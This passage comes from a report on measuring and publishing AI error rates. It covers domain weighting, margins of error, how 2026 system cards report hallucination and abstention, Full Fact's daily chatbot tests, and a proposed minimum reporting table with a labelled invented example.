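Claim-level rates have the same problem. A model that writes long legal answers and short software answers makes most of its claims about law, so its pooled rate mostly reflects law. Checking an equal number of claims per response, as *HalluHard* tries to do, largely removes this effect.

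This reversal can't happen if every model gets the same questions and the error rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly. Each domain then has the same weight in one model's pooled rate as in another's, so a model with a lower rate in every domain must have a lower rate overall. In the table, B's pooled rate is still lower by this measure, but A is no longer better in both subjects. A answers 32% of the law questions wrongly and B answers 10% wrongly, because B declined most of them.

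Pooling results can also hide a change without reversing it. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute made it more biased about others. The combined results showed no such effect, but when the study separated ambiguous contexts from the rest, it found significant harm for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

### Weighting the domains to match a use

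A benchmark's overall rate weights each domain by its number of questions, which may be unrelated to how people use the model. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* built 1,000-question tests with four mixes of questions, and the average model's accuracy varied by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean.

To fit the rate to a particular use, an evaluator multiplies each domain's rate *r* by the share *w* of the user's questions in that domain and adds the results:

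weighted rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues take these shares from an operational profile, a software engineering term for a description of how often users make each kind of request. A company could estimate one from a sample of its chat logs.

A firm whose questions are 90% law and 10% software can weight the table's error rates by that mix. With the rates for all questions, it should expect A to answer about 29% of its questions wrongly and B about 10%. If the firm cares more about how far it can trust an answer on a given mix of subjects, it can apply the same weights to the error rates for attempted questions. This gives 36.5% for A and 46% for B, so the firm would then prefer A to B.

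The domain weights can also change which model does best on a single measure. When wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions, A gives fewer than B unless law makes up more than about 24% of the user's questions, in which case B gives fewer. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, the top two models swapped places when the questions were chosen to suit a legal chatbot.

Weighting changes the margin of error too. If the domain rates are independent, the standard error of the weighted rate is

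√(*w*₁²*SE*₁² + *w*₂²*SE*₂² + …)

where each *SE* is one domain's standard error. For the firm, B's 46% has a margin of about 20 points because it depends almost entirely on the 20 law questions B attempted. A's 36.5% has a margin of about 10 points. The 9.5-point gap between them is well within what chance could produce, so the firm needs more law questions before it chooses on that basis.

Weighting corrects the mix of domains but not the choice of questions within each one. If the law questions all concern obscure judgments and the firm's staff mostly ask about common contract terms, the weighted error rate will still be too high for their work. The firm would also have to weight by rarity and task type, and even then weighting can't correct for kinds of questions that the test leaves out.

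## What a published error rate should state

A law firm can weight a model's error rates by its own mix of questions only if the evaluator has published a rate for each subject and the counts behind it. Developers rarely publish both. They publish many of their error rates in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and risks.

### How developers publish error rates now

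Three cards from 2026 show the range: Anthropic's June *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5; OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, an August update covering two ChatGPT models; and Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Card | What it reports | Abstentions | Split by domain | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Wrong share of all questions; share right minus share wrong | 26.6% | No | None stated |
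| GPT-5.6 | Share of claims that are false; share of responses with a false claim | No | No, but one set of prompts combines medicine, law and finance | One model's gains described as statistically significant |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Share right minus share wrong | In a chart | No | A mention of error bars |

The Sonnet 5 card is the most useful of the three. Anthropic ran the model on AA-Omniscience without search and reports that it got 46.9% of the questions right, declined 26.6% and got 26.5% wrong. Readers can work out other error rates from these figures. Wrong answers made up 36% of Sonnet 5's attempts and 50% of the replies that weren't correct. For the larger Claude Mythos 5, the card's figures imply corresponding rates of 22% and 79%. Mythos 5 made fewer errors, but Sonnet 5 was much more likely to decline when it didn't have the right answer. Anthropic adds that the second half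 of Sonnet 5's training run had problems, which may have affected these results.

The section on this test doesn't give the number of questions, which makes small differences hard to interpret. Sonnet 5's share of wrong answers is 3.8 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6's. If Anthropic used all 6,000 questions, the margin of error on that gap is about 1.6 points, treating the two results as separate samples. If it used only the 600 public ones, the margin is about 5 points and the gap could easily be due to chance. For the next test, which measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, Anthropic gives the sample size (904) and 95% intervals.

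The September card says that Anthropic used the public questions. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, which Anthropic describes as slightly below Mythos 5's but within error bars. So Mythos 5 must have scored at least about 0.57 in this comparison, although the June card gave it 0.53. Someone who compared the 0.57 with the June figure would wrongly conclude that Mythos 5.1 had outscored Mythos 5. A different set of questions could explain the change in Mythos 5's score, since the margin of error on a net score from 600 questions is about 0.06.

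OpenAI's August card gives error rates by claim and by response, but only in a chart. The text describes only relative improvements. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than an earlier model, which could mean a fall from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to check the answers. The text also doesn't state whether the models could search the web. For its health tests, OpenAI prints the average response length beside the scores, because longer responses have more chances to earn points. The same figure would help readers interpret the response-level error rates.

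A model's name may not identify which version a developer tested. When OpenAI released the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, it kept the July version in its coding tool, so two models with the same name were in use at once. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has since listed two October updates for GPT-6 Luna.

Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gives only the percentage of correct answers on a test of short factual questions. It does not show how many of the other questions the model declined to answer.

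### Measurements on real user traffic

OpenAI chose the prompts in the August card to show where hallucinations are most likely, and it warns that the results don't reflect how often ChatGPT hallucinates in practice. One set represents real conversations heavy in factual claims, another contains conversations users had flagged for errors, and the third has difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. The first set is probably closest to normal use, but many people ask ChatGPT for things with few facts to check, such as a friendlier version of an email.

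OpenAI has published rates for more ordinary traffic. EliteContentMarketer's *AI Hallucination Rate 2026* (2026), a collection of published statistics, quotes these results from the 2025 GPT-5 card for models with search:

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5 without extended reasoning | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 12.9% | 9.6% | 26% |
| Responses with a major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | 44% |

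OpenAI could have advertised either improvement. The two improvements differ partly because the second measure leaves out minor errors, and perhaps also because the number of claims per response changed.

The same collection reports that OpenAI's grader agreed with human assessors 75% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with such low error rates. If a grader flags 10% of claims and disagrees with people on 25%, then at least 15% of all claims must be ones that the grader passed and people marked as wrong. Either the grader missed many errors, the people were often wrong, or the sample contained unusually many doubtful claims. To correct the published rate, a reader would need to know how OpenAI chose the sample and how many of the disagreements were over claims that only the people marked as wrong.

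Changes in what people ask also affect error rates measured on real traffic. If people bring harder questions to a better model, its error rate may rise even though it would have done better on the old questions. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the conversations are private. An evaluator can partly make up for these problems by stating when the sample was taken, what share of it concerned each subject and how many conversations had no factual claims.

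### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, publishes its test questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked responses by hand on five criteria: factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions.

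None of the chatbots repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. Some presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. An ordinary factual test would easily miss these answers, because a rule correct for England may match the answer key even if the user lives in Scotland.

Full Fact summarizes its results in phrases such as "a handful of cases" and puts the questions, reference answers and full analysis in an appendix. Publishing the reference answers lets readers challenge the marking. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact also promises to publish the results in full, though developers could then train their models on the questions.

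Ten weeks of daily questions produce 1,540 answers per chatbot, but to only 22 questions. If a chatbot gets one question wrong every day and the rest right, its error rate is 4.5%, and a second such question would double it. The design is much better suited to finding out whether a chatbot changes its answer from one day to the next, which a single run can't show.

### Existing reporting standards

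Several proposals already set out what evaluators should publish. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2019) asks developers to describe a model's intended uses, the data they tested it on and the measures they chose. It also asks them to break down results by relevant groups and conditions and to explain how they estimated uncertainty.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, which tests models under standard conditions and reports several of seven measures for each task: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Reporting calibration alongside accuracy lets readers see when a highly accurate model is poorly calibrated, but accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an abstention.

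*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol and colleagues, 2024) documents the test instead of the model, including its purpose, data, method and limitations. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. They recommend that evaluators define what they are measuring, choose representative questions, analyze the errors and give evidence that the test measures what it is meant to.

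These proposals cover all kinds of benchmarks, so they don't specify some details that are essential for an error rate. Jackson and colleagues are more specific about one, arguing that benchmarks should measure abstention and calibration as well as correct answers.

### A minimum report

The table combines these proposals with the problems that earlier sections described.

| Item | What to state | What can happen without it |
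|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Number of correct, partly correct, wrong and declined answers in each domain | A model looks reliable because it declines most questions |
| Fraction | Numerator and denominator of every rate | The same results appear as 12%, 13% or 60% |
| Unit | Question, claim or response, with the average number of claims per response | Long responses look worse even if each claim is equally reliable |
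| Selection | Where the questions came from, and how many the evaluator discarded and why | Removing easy questions turns a 2% rate into 20% |
| Instruction | Exact wording about guessing and abstaining, including any penalty | A model told to guess seems to know less about its own limits |
| Setup | Dated model version, tools and reasoning setting | Readers apply a rate measured with search to a model without it |
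| Runs | How many, and how the evaluator combined them | Intermittent errors go unnoticed |
| Grader | Share of wrong answers it catches and share of right ones it marks wrong, by domain | Many of the recorded errors may be correct answers |
| Uncertainty | An interval for every rate and the method used | Readers mistake chance differences for real ones |
| Benchmark | Version, date and set of questions | Readers compare scores from different tests |

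Reporting most of this takes little extra work, because an evaluator has to count the outcomes and choose the settings anyway. Measuring the grader's accuracy takes much more, since a benchmark with six domains would need a separate human check in each.

An evaluator with more money could also count how many wrong answers came with a warning, since confident and hedged errors both count as wrong under the four outcomes. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 mentions "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

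### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. An evaluator tests the 2 November version of Model X on version 2.0 of a private benchmark of short questions, without search and at high reasoning effort. The evaluator wrote 4,000 questions and discarded 2,200 that four other models all answered correctly, which left 600 in each of three domains. The evaluator instructs the model to decline if it is less than 50% sure. An AI grader marks the answers, and experts who checked a sample from each domain found that it marks 95% of wrong answers as wrong.

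The counts come from the first of three runs. The other two produced totals of 262 and 279 wrong answers.

| | Law | Medicine | Software | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 240 | 300 | 480 | 1,020 |
| Partly correct | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong | 180 | 30 | 60 | 270 |
| Declined | 150 | 240 | 30 | 420 |
| Wrong share of all questions | 30% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 95% interval | 26% to 34% | 3.5% to 7.0% | 7.8% to 12.7% | 13% to 17% |
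| Wrong share of attempts | 40% | 8% | 11% | 20% |
| Right answers that the grader marks wrong | 1% | 4% | 1% | 2% |

A headline would probably give Model X's error rate as 15%, which is far from its rate in law or medicine. The risk of error is higher still for a lawyer who already has an answer from the model, because it was wrong on 40% of the law questions it attempted.

The error rate in medicine is low partly because the model declined 40% of the questions. A clinic with staff to handle those questions might accept this, but a patient using the model alone would often get no answer. The grader also marks 4% of correct answers as wrong, so about 14 of the 30 errors recorded in medicine are probably correct answers, compared with only about three of the 180 in law.

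Evaluations should also report the number of discarded questions, so that readers can see how much the selection may have raised the error rate. If Model X would have answered all 2,200 discarded questions correctly, its error rate on the original 4,000 would be about 7%. The true rate could be higher, because the model might have failed some of them.

Suppose Model Y gets 90 questions wrong in each domain. Its overall error rate is also 15%, so it would tie with Model X on a single score, even though it makes half as many errors in law and three times as many in medicine.

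### The case for one number

The table has 32 figures for one model and three domains. A buyer comparing 36 models across six domains would have 864 outcome counts to read, in addition to the other figures. A single score lets the buyer narrow the list to a few models and study only those in detail.

Few people have time to read more. Anthropic's September card is at least 210 pages long, and the results on factual hallucination take up about two of them. Even *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed review of Anthropic's November card by someone who has reviewed many earlier ones, focuses on what is new.

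A single score also needs fewer questions, because a small set can give a good estimate of the overall score but not of the score on each topic. Artificial Analysis found that, across 86 models, net scores on its public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, with a correlation of 0.991.

Choosing which number to publish is difficult. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience leaderboard ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, at 67%, but MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. MiniCPM5-1B is a very small model that presumably declined almost all the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Buyers who relied on a ranking by hallucination rate alone would choose a model that can answer few of their questions.

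### Would more scores invite selective quotation?

Publishing more error rates gives companies more to choose from. With 42 topics and three ways to calculate an error rate, a developer has 126 rates per model and can nearly always find one that looks good. For example, OpenAI's August card reports that GPT-5.6 Luna reduced errors by over 60% on medical, legal and financial prompts but by only about 30% on each of the other two sets. An advertisement could mention only the first result.

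A developer that publishes a single score can still choose which benchmark, reasoning setting and fraction to report, and the choice is harder to detect. If the developer publishes the full counts, a journalist or competitor can calculate the rates that were left out of an advertisement.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by choosing the headline measure before the test and using it for every model and release. They can also keep the main page short by putting the detailed counts in a file that anyone can download. This won't help people who see only the advertisement, and a developer that runs its own tests can still change the measure between releases, though an outside evaluator has less reason to do so.

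The headline itself can contain two numbers without becoming hard to read, such as "79% right, 12% wrong" for Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience.
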